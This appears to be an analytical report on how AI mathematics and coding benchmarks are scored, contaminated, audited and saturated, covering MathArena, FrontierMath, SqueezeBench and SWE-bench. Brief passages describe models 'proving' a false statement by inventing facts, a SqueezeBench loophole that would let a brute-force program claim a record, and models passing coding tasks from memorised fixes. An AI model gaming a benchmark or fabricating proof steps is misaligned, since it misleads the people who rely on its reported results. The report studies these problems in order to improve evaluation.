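An evaluator can also have the model solve each problem many times and submit the most common answer. This is called majority voting, and papers often label the result maj@k or cons@k, where k is the number of samples. Unlike retrying code until it passes tests, majority voting needs no outside check. It works because there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, so correct solutions agree more often than mistakes do.

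Take a problem that a model gets right with probability p on each try, and suppose that no two of its wrong answers are ever the same. If at least two of k samples are right, the right answer wins the vote. If exactly one is right, all k answers differ, and picking one at random gives the right answer with probability 1/k. The chance of success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k − (k − 1)p(1 − p)^(k−1)

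For p = 0.4, the results are:

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40.0% | 40.0% | 61.1% | 90.5% | 99.7% |

Voting does the reverse when a model keeps making the same mistake. If the right answer comes up 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent, more samples make the vote more likely to fail. A benchmark contains both kinds of problem. Suppose nine problems in ten are like the one in the table, and the model always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. A single sample would score 36 percent on average, and a vote among sixteen would score almost 90 percent.

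Such a score is legitimate, but it describes a system that does sixteen times as much work per problem. Readers can easily confuse it with an average over many runs, such as DeepSeek's pass@1 on AIME 2024, which is the mean of 64 samples. Averaging makes the figure more stable without changing its expected value.

Code tools change what a MATH problem tests. One line of Python would have prevented the addition error in Vals AI's example, and a short program can try every case in many counting problems. Evaluators who want to know how useful a model is in practice may prefer to allow code tools. Since August 2026, MathArena has given every model Python and other mathematical software, but no internet access, because the answers are in published papers.

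### o3-mini as measured by OpenAI and by Vals AI

OpenAI reported a score of 97.9 percent on MATH-500 for o3-mini at high reasoning effort. Vals AI measured 91.8 percent. The gap is about 30 problems and more than four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Vals AI's scores for o3 and o4-mini are also lower than OpenAI's, by 3.5 and 4.0 points.

Several features of Vals AI's set-up could contribute:

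- It drew its own sample of 500 problems from MATH, so the two tests may not contain the same ones.
- Its prompt includes a solved example and asks the model to answer "clearly and concisely".
- It marks answers with the rule-based program released with PRM800K, OpenAI's set of labelled solution steps, and such programs make mostly false fails.
- Its leaderboard gives no effort setting for o3-mini, while OpenAI's 97.9 is for high effort.

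Nobody has changed these one at a time, so we don't know how many points each accounts for. Reasoning effort could account for much of the gap. Vals AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 91.6 percent with extended thinking and 76.8 without. It also has two entries for Grok 3 Mini Reasoning at the same price, scoring 94.2 and 70.2 percent. The higher-scoring entry takes more than twice as long to answer, so it was probably run at a higher effort.

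Comparing scores across evaluators can give implausible results. Vals AI measured DeepSeek R1 at 92.2 percent, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, at 94.1 percent. The smaller model's higher score more likely reflects a difference in harness than greater ability.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a flawless answer checker can credit a bad solution, because it evaluates only the final answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid and fails on almost any other fraction. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a program for an AIME problem and gave the right output without being able to run it, apparently from memory.

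*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using language models in economic theory, cites research in which models got credit for correct answers reached through invalid steps. Reported accuracy then overstates how well a model reasons. A strict checker causes the opposite error when it marks correct answers wrong, but no change to the rules for comparing answers would remove the overstatement.

Marking the reasoning as well is much harder than comparing two short answers. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares human and model graders on university-level proofs. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it by inventing facts, such as the false claim that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain. Human graders gave these proofs 0 out of 1, but nearly every leading model judge gave them 0.9. On another problem with a false premise, the model judges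 took marks off solutions that pointed out the error.

A proof assistant avoids this problem. In Lean, the most widely used one, the model writes its proof as code, and the software accepts it only if every step follows. MathArena uses both kinds of marking on questions from recent research papers. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol got 91.5 percent of the final answers right but proved only 35.8 percent of the Lean statements. Claude Opus 5.5 got fewer final answers right, 82.1 percent, but proved more of the Lean statements, 47.2 percent.

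The two tests use different problems, and writing a proof in Lean is a separate skill, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many right answers had bad reasoning behind them. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 did better on the Lean proofs because it is better at programming. They also acknowledge that final-answer questions can reward shortcuts and guesses. On the August questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers and presented all of them as guesses. Some guesses will be right, and an answer checker gives those the same mark as an answer backed by a proof.

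## LiveCodeBench, MathArena and FrontierMath: new, dated and private problems

A model can't have memorised a problem written after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. Evaluators can therefore avoid most contamination by dating every problem and scoring each model only on those that appeared after its cutoff. LiveCodeBench does this with programming contests and MathArena with mathematics competitions. FrontierMath instead keeps nearly all its problems unpublished.

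New, dated and private problems make a high score more believable, but they don't stop scores from rising. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best result rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, largely because models had become much better at mathematics.

### LiveCodeBench: programming contests by date

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. Thousands of people enter these contests, so unclear wording tends to get noticed. Each problem has 17 scoring tests on average, more than twice as many as in HumanEval. LeetCode keeps its tests hidden, so for those problems GPT-4 Turbo wrote programs that generate test inputs.

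LiveCodeBench left out the hardest contest problems. Most models in early 2024 scored close to zero on them, so the problems would not have separated good models from bad ones.

LiveCodeBench has four tasks:

- Code generation: write a program from a description, as in HumanEval.
- Self-repair: fix a program that failed, given the error message or the failed test.
- Code execution: work out what a given program returns for a given input.
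- Test output prediction: work out the right output for an input from the description alone.

Reflexion and AgentCoder depend on the last skill when they write their own tests. Models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, but the gaps between them differed from task to task. On problems of medium difficulty, a round of repair raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 24.5 to 36.9 percent, but Gemini Pro's only from 8.5 to 9.4 percent.

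To look for contamination, Jain and colleagues compared each model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. If the developer had not published a cutoff, they used the model's release date. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60 percent of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, when they say DeepSeek's models were released. GPT-4o's official cutoff was November 2023, and its score fell on LeetCode problems from that month onwards.

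GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and Mistral Large showed no comparable drop on the same problems. GPT-4 Turbo is the most useful control because its training data ended in April 2023, before the earliest problem. Its steady scores suggest that the contests stayed about equally hard, so harder problems probably don't explain the other models' drops. Those drops also occurred mainly on LeetCode problems and hardly at all on AtCoder's, as one would expect if the training data had contained LeetCode solutions.

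The evidence against Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, is weaker. It solved 36.5 percent of the problems up to January 2024 and 28.3 percent of the later ones. If the problems are spread evenly over the months, that drop is slightly less than two standard errors.

Jain and colleagues also compared scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The correlation was only 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. Base models and commercial models scored about the same on both, while many instruction-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+. The smallest DeepSeek chat model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8 percent on HumanEval+ and 26.3 percent on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. The largest DeepSeek chat model was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+ and 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench as a whole.

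Jain and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect overfitting to HumanEval. The open base models did about equally well on both tests, so the cause is probably the later training. That training need not have included copied problems, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised HumanEval scores, and many open models train on large sets of similar exercises. The later training also raised three of these models' scores on LiveCodeBench by 7 to 10 points.

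Dating the problems prevents contamination only while new ones keep being added. To compare other models fairly with DeepSeek's, Jain and colleagues had to drop all problems dated before September 2023, which left 349 of the 511. Each newer model has to be tested on later problems, so scores from 2024 and 2026 come from different problems, and comparing them requires checking whether the later ones are harder.

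### MathArena: competitions within days

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems from competitions a few hours to a few days after they took place. Few developers could train a model on the new problems in that time. The leaderboard marks any model that came out after the competition, since its training data might include the problems. By late 2025, the team had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven of that year's competitions.

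The AIME and three university-run contests (HMMT, BRUMO and CMIMC) ask for final answers. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) require proofs. The last source, Project Euler, is a website whose problems usually need a program, so the models could run code on them.

**AIME 2024.** To see whether older contests had leaked into training data, Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They used human results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. A model that matched the top 1 percent of contestants in 2025, for example, should also have matched them in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 contest, and a preview version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known.

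*VeRA* reports that scores on AIME 2024 dropped when only the numbers in the problems changed. This drop supports the same conclusion, and it can't be explained by that year's problems happening to suit language models.

Problems in a new competition may resemble ones that are already online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a web-searching agent, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar problems for 8 of the 30 from AIME and 1 of the 30 from HMMT.

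MathArena says that these eight problems were mostly easy and didn't affect the overall results. That is plausible for the best models, which would have solved nearly all of them anyway. But a weak model that would otherwise have solved only 30 percent of them could gain almost 19 percentage points on the whole contest. A publication date rules out copying the problem itself, but a model may still have seen the trick that solves it.

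Competitions have few problems, so chance affects scores more than it does on MATH. MathArena therefore has each model answer every problem four times and reports the average. GPT-5 led the four final-answer competitions with 91.3 percent, followed by Grok 4 Fast with 90.6 and Grok 4 with 90.4. MathArena reports a margin of 2.4 points either way for GPT-5's score and places its rank between first and fourth.

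The margin comes from treating all 520 answers, four to each of 130 problems, as independent. This is reasonable for measuring how well GPT-5 does on these particular problems. It makes the margin too narrow for predicting performance on similar competitions, because a model that fails a problem once often fails it again. If the four answers to each problem always agreed, that margin would be twice as wide, at 4.9 points.

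Grading errors also matter more on a short test. A rule-based checker and a language model both marked every answer, and a person reviewed each case where the two marks differed. The team also looked for suspiciously short responses, which the company serving the model may have cut off.

**Proofs.** Experts wrote a marking scheme for the olympiads that gave points for partial progress, and two of them independently graded each proof without knowing which model had produced it. GPT-5 scored highest of six models on the 2025 IMO, with 16 out of 42 points (38 percent). A human contestant needed 19 for a bronze medal.

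GPT-5 reached that 38 percent with the help of a selection procedure. For each proof it submitted, the model wrote 32 candidates and compared them in a knockout tournament. One of the judges looked at some of the raw proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10 percent without this selection. GPT-5's 24 submitted proofs cost about $200 to produce.

Reading the proofs also revealed faults that an answer checker can't detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to find a proof, it often cited theorems that don't exist. Grok 4 frequently gave an answer with almost no argument. It scored 90.4 percent on the final-answer competitions and 12 percent on the IMO, although the IMO problems are also much harder.

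Kangaroo, an easier contest, was already saturated when MathArena tested models on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used MathArena's data to see how hard a problem models could solve in 2025. Several models scored above 95 percent at every level of difficulty up to the thirteenth of the AIME's fifteen problems. On the last two problems, GPT-5 averaged 69 percent but solved each at least once in four attempts, so its shortfall was more in reliability than in ability. The average is based on four problems from two versions of the contest.

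Models soon scored highly on proof competitions too. Google's Deep Think and other experimental models solved five of the six problems at the same IMO where GPT-5 scored 38 percent. A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95 percent on the 2026 USAMO, according to intelligibberish's blog post *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. The best open model in that comparison scored 44.6 percent, so the USAMO could still distinguish between some models.

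Balunovic and colleagues predicted that final-answer competitions might be saturated by 2026. MathArena doesn't use a fixed set of problems, so the team could move to questions from new research papers, but GPT-6.1 Sol already scores 91.5 percent on those, which leaves little room for improvement.

### FrontierMath: private problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath uses problems that mathematicians wrote for it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code before it submits an answer of a specified type, which a program checks.

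Because the problems are secret, Epoch can reuse them for years. It can also let models search the web during the test, because they can find research papers but not the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains. However, outsiders can't check the problems, the answers or the grading.

#### OpenAI's access

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it. Balunovic and colleagues criticise such arrangements for giving some developers an advantage. A company with the problems and solutions could train on them, or choose between versions of a model by their scores on the problems.

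Epoch's response has been to publish what OpenAI can see and to keep some material back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the details. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20 completely. Epoch can then compare a model's scores on the two parts. These are the results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

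| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held back by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the problems that OpenAI had, the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved in two runs, five were among the 20 that Epoch had held back.

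The comparison makes large-scale cheating unlikely, but it couldn't reveal a gain of a few points. With only 53 problems held back in Tiers 1 to 3, a difference of less than about 15 points could be chance. OpenAI also had the texts of those 53 problems, though not the solutions.

The same model can also score differently with a different harness (the program around the model). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* warns that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o3-mini without Epoch's involvement. OpenAI may have used more computation or a more powerful harness, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290.

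#### Errors in the answer key

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Two of the 43 are public, as systems-analysis.ru notes, and the main scores use the other 41.

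Errors on this scale placed an unnoticed limit on earlier scores. If a third of the reference answers had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67 percent. Specialists had vetted the problems, but hardly anyone else could see them. Public benchmarks also contain errors, but their users can find and report them.

Epoch has since begun reviewing other organisations' benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced four new verdicts in *The Epoch Brief*, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four more benchmarks didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

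#### From 5 to 97.6 percent

The table shows how Tier 4 scores rose. Epoch measured GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro on the original problems. The scores on the corrected problems come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page introducing that model.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5 | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13 | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 | original |
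| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | corrected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | corrected |

Some of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and the later models must come from the corrected answers, but the table can't show how much because it lists no model's scores on both versions.

A score of 97.6 percent is 40 problems out of 41. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that GPT-6 Astra also solved the tier's last unsolved problem. Epoch declared the tier saturated that month. The tier had lasted 14 months, compared with about four years for HumanEval and MATH, although its problems are far harder.

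Tier 4 also has too few problems to rank the leading models reliably. The Wilson interval for a score of 40 out of 41 runs from 87 percent to just under 100. GPT-6 Astra solved four more problems than Claude Fable 5.1, a difference that wouldn't be statistically significant even in a problem-by-problem comparison.

OpenAI's access can explain little of GPT-6 Astra's score. Even if all seven problems removed in June came from the 20 that Epoch had held back, 13 of those would remain, and the model would have solved at least 12 of them, since it missed only one problem in the whole tier. Claude Fable 5.1, developed by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reached 87.8 percent without that access.

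Results on unsolved problems also show that the improvement is real, because there was no answer to leak. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument over credit that followed and quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the affair, who called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion.

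GPT-6 Astra also contributed to two results on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and the model helped lower it to 186. For unusually large gaps, the model improved a term in the known bound that had stood for more than 80 years.

Many mathematicians now find such models useful in their own work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

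Tier 4's saturation therefore reflects a large gain in mathematical ability, but it is much weaker evidence about other skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics rating Epoch had recorded but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

### Unsolved problems as tests

Individual discoveries show that a system can do something new, but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI's launch page reports two results on primes and doesn't list the problems the model failed to solve. To measure a success rate, an evaluator has to choose the problems beforehand and count the failures.

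First Proof, a project that tests models on research problems, did this with ten problems in June 2026. The best model got six or seven basically right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Epoch has gone further by using problems that no one has solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean within a fixed budget.

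Unsolved problems remove the risk of a leaked answer, and Lean removes most doubt about grading, but neither prevents saturation. Systems have already exhausted older Lean benchmarks whose problems had known solutions. For example, four systems have reportedly solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate competition. Open problems also become weaker tests once they are solved, because the solution becomes public and the next system may simply repeat it.

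#### SqueezeBench

Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026) propose *SqueezeBench*, a test in which a problem stays usable after a success but becomes harder. Each of its ten problems defines a function f(n) whose exact values are known only for small n. The benchmark keeps a lower and an upper bound on each function, called records, and systems try to narrow the gap between them.

One of the problems concerns Golomb rulers, which have marks at whole-number positions, with no two pairs of marks the same distance apart. f(n) is the length of the shortest such ruler with n marks. With three marks, the answer is 3, because marks at 0, 1 and 3 give the distances 1, 2 and 3, while marks at 0, 1 and 2 would give the distance 1 twice. With four marks, the shortest ruler has length 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6, for example. Finding the shortest ruler quickly becomes impractical as n grows, and mathematicians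 know the answer only up to 28 marks.

To replace a record, a system submits a new function and proves three statements about it in Lean:

1. It is a valid bound on f for every n.
2. It is no worse than the current record at any n.
3. It is strictly better for at least one n.

Two independent programs check the proofs. Unlike a test that requires a complete solution, the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, because an improvement at a single n is enough.

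The original rules let a system submit a program that finds f(n) by trying every possibility, because f is itself a correct bound. Nobody could ever improve on that record, and mathematicians would learn nothing new from it. To prevent this, the benchmark now computes each new record for every n up to 100 within a fixed budget, which such a search would exceed. A person still has to check for programs that start searching only above n = 100.

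Manrique and colleagues began with simple bounds and gave agents running Claude Opus 5 up to an hour on each of the 20 records. The agents made 82 accepted improvements. Newer agents, nearly all running Claude Fable 5.1, then had up to about two hours per record. They made another 60 and improved 19 of the 20 records again. The bounds for rulers with 28 marks changed as follows:

| | Lower record | Upper record | Gap |
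|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 378 | 43,065 | 42,687 |
| After the Opus 5 agents | 529 | 1,570 | 1,041 |
| After the newer agents | 536 | 585 | 49 |

The true value is 585. Anyone can check a ruler of that length, but the only known proof that no shorter one exists is an enormous computer search that would exceed the benchmark's budget. The lower record can reach 585 only if someone finds a proof that fits within it.

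So far, SqueezeBench has mostly measured how well agents find known mathematics and prove it in Lean. The agents could search the web, and one of them adapted a Lean proof that was already public. Only one record may go beyond the literature. It concerns graphs (networks of points and lines) in which every line belongs to exactly one triangle. It shows that such a graph with 50 points has at most 140 triangles, while the best bound that Manrique and colleagues could derive from published work is 144. For eight of the ten problems, at least one record is still well behind the published bounds, so agents can still improve those records by using known results.

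The two rounds also don't compare the models fairly, because the newer agents had more time, started from better records and could consult GPT-6 Astra. Manrique and colleagues recommend starting every system from the same records with the same budget, but nobody has yet done so. Even then, the results would be 20 pairs of functions to compare rather than a single score. All ten problems come from one branch of mathematics, extremal combinatorics. If the remaining improvements are too hard for every system, progress could stop without the benchmark being saturated.

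### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners argued in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), that AI companies harm mathematics by treating major open problems as a benchmark. They accepted that language models can now solve such problems in many fields.

The medallists' reason is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026). Famous problems used to be good markers of progress because whoever solved one had usually found a new method that others could use. A company that wants only the solution has little reason to develop or explain the method. *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) reports the declaration's warning that producing true and false statements ever faster could destroy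 the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that even people who want only useful answers, not explanations, need understanding, because without it they can't work out which question they need answered.

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but mathematicians were not unanimous. Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign it (*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, 2026). In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no individual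 can fully absorb. A community of mathematicians could interpret an AI system's proof in the same way.

The declaration weakens the common inference that whoever solves a problem understands the solution. When a person solves a famous problem, colleagues can usually assume that the person understands why the result is true and could apply the method elsewhere. A checked proof from an AI system doesn't justify that assumption, because it establishes only that the result is true. The declaration doesn't suggest that the scores are inflated, so it gives no reason to doubt that the models solved the problems.

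On SqueezeBench, the newer agents improved the upper record for Golomb rulers with up to 100 marks partly by importing published tables of the best known rulers. Lean verified every ruler, and the record for 100 marks fell from 20,002 to 8,831. The improvement counts the same as one from a new method for constructing rulers.

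## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: a successor benchmark audited and dropped

SWE-bench replaced HumanEval as the leading coding test. It requires a model to modify a large existing program rather than write one short function. Each of the 2,294 tasks comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub and is based on a user's fault report or feature request that a developer resolved by changing the code. The model receives the report or request and the code as it was before the developer's change, then edits the files and submits its changes as a patch.

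The benchmark grades the patch by running the project's own tests. Some fail on the old code and pass after the developer's change, so they check whether the patch fixes the problem. Others pass both before and after that change, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch must pass both kinds of test, which are hidden from the model.

SWE-bench's tests often reject correct repairs, whereas HumanEval's few tests let wrong programs through. A developer wrote SWE-bench's tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair that works equally well may fail them. In 2026 OpenAI audited two benchmarks built this way, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and dropped both.

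### How OpenAI filtered SWE-bench in 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning in the exact words they chose while discussing the change. A model that has only the user's report can't infer that the test requires a warning, let alone its wording.

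To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for vagueness in its description and for tests that reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or more excluded a task. The review flagged unfair tests in 61.1 percent of tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3 percent, and removed 68.3 percent in all. OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

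GPT-4o's best score was 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent on Verified. Agents also did better within each band of difficulty, which suggests that the review mainly removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

The reviewers didn't rate whether tests also accepted bad patches, although they could mention it in a comment. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked for this problem in the results of a GPT-4 agent whose patches had passed the tests on 112 of the 500 tasks. They judged 25 of those patches wrong or incomplete, and found that for another 37, the user's report or the discussion below it contained the solution. Counting those 62 as failures lowers the agent's score from 22.4 to 10.0 percent.

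That is probably too harsh. Agents normally receive the issue report without the discussion, so some of the leaked solutions may never have reached the model. One of the study's examples of a wrong patch also looks correct. The developers reversed a dictionary and the model reversed its keys, but in Python both give the keys in reverse order.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, the top score on Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. The auditors selected the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

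The reviewers found 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent) so faulty that they would be extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow and required details of the solution that the description doesn't mention. In 26 they were too broad and checked for extra behaviour that the description doesn't specify. The other seven had assorted problems.

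One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams left out type hints, the notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A model can make the diagrams show type hints without a function of that name, but the tests then stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

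A wide case comes from sympy, Python's algebra library. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the description, it misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer fixed this and two other reported problems in one change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

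The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark is faulty. A task that o3 solves every time is unlikely to have tests that reject good patches, but it may well have tests that accept bad ones, and auditing only the tasks o3 had trouble with would miss those.

### Reference fixes from memory

GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, need a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that `edit_only` was perhaps added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, so it was drawing on knowledge of later versions.

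OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and could have given the answer away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

All three models recalled some of the fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini described the problem and wrote out the fix with the right line numbers. For another task, Claude named the file and the method, and quoted the lines the developers had removed along with the comment above them. OpenAI published examples but didn't count the tasks each model remembered, so the audit doesn't show how many points recall added to their scores.

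Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's developers, argues that public data doesn't make the benchmark invalid, because scores started near zero. The low early scores show that having the projects' code in the training data wasn't enough to solve the tasks, but they are weaker evidence about the models of late 2025, which were trained after the benchmark itself had been public for about two years.

### A ceiling below 100 percent

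If a model can't honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, its highest honest score on Verified is 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0 percent. Over all 500 tasks, that score means the model passed 475, including at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

A score like that could mean that the model remembered the fixes. The model could also have guessed what the tests required, since a programmer who knows a project's conventions might well choose the name `get_annotation`. Or the auditors may have been too strict, and some of the 82 tasks were merely hard. OpenAI's examples suggest that memory is probably part of the explanation, but nobody has determined how many of the 57 tasks each explanation accounts for.

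Others have put the ceiling higher. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI evaluators, reports that SWE-bench's original creators place it between 87 and 95 percent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks had errors, though Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

When most leading models scored about 80 percent, Olivia Watkins, one of the evaluators interviewed, thought that models might already have reached the highest score possible by legitimately solving tasks. OpenAI's own figures suggest they could still improve a little. A model with 400 correct patches, 31 of them for faulty tasks, has solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks and failed 49. But no one could tell from the score alone whether a rise from 80 to 81 percent came from solving five more sound tasks or from five more lucky guesses at a function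 name.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as the replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. To discourage developers from training on the public tasks, Scale took them from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. When a task description was vague, experts added the missing requirements instead of discarding the task. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center moved its public dashboard to the public tasks, which cover four programming languages.

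The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* raised the first objection a day after OpenAI's recommendation. It reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help, that found many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

Another task's tests required a wrong answer. The project had an operator that should report whether a value is missing from a list, and a bug made it do the reverse. The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses tests copied from before the fix. Those tests require the answer "false" when the operator checks whether 3 is missing from a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct program fails.

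OpenAI's own audit appeared on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that read the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set.
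- Five software engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent.

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and wrote, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." It named no replacement. Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two.

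The broken tasks put the ceiling on scores at 75 to 77 percent, above the 70 percent given in an industry article (Hyrax, 2026). The lower figure subtracts the full 30 percent of tasks found to be broken, but some of those have tests that let incomplete patches pass, which raises scores. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1 percent of the public set, and the engineers in 9.4 percent. Without those tasks, 23 to 25 percent have faults that would reject a good patch. The best models had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so they were already above the corrected ceiling.

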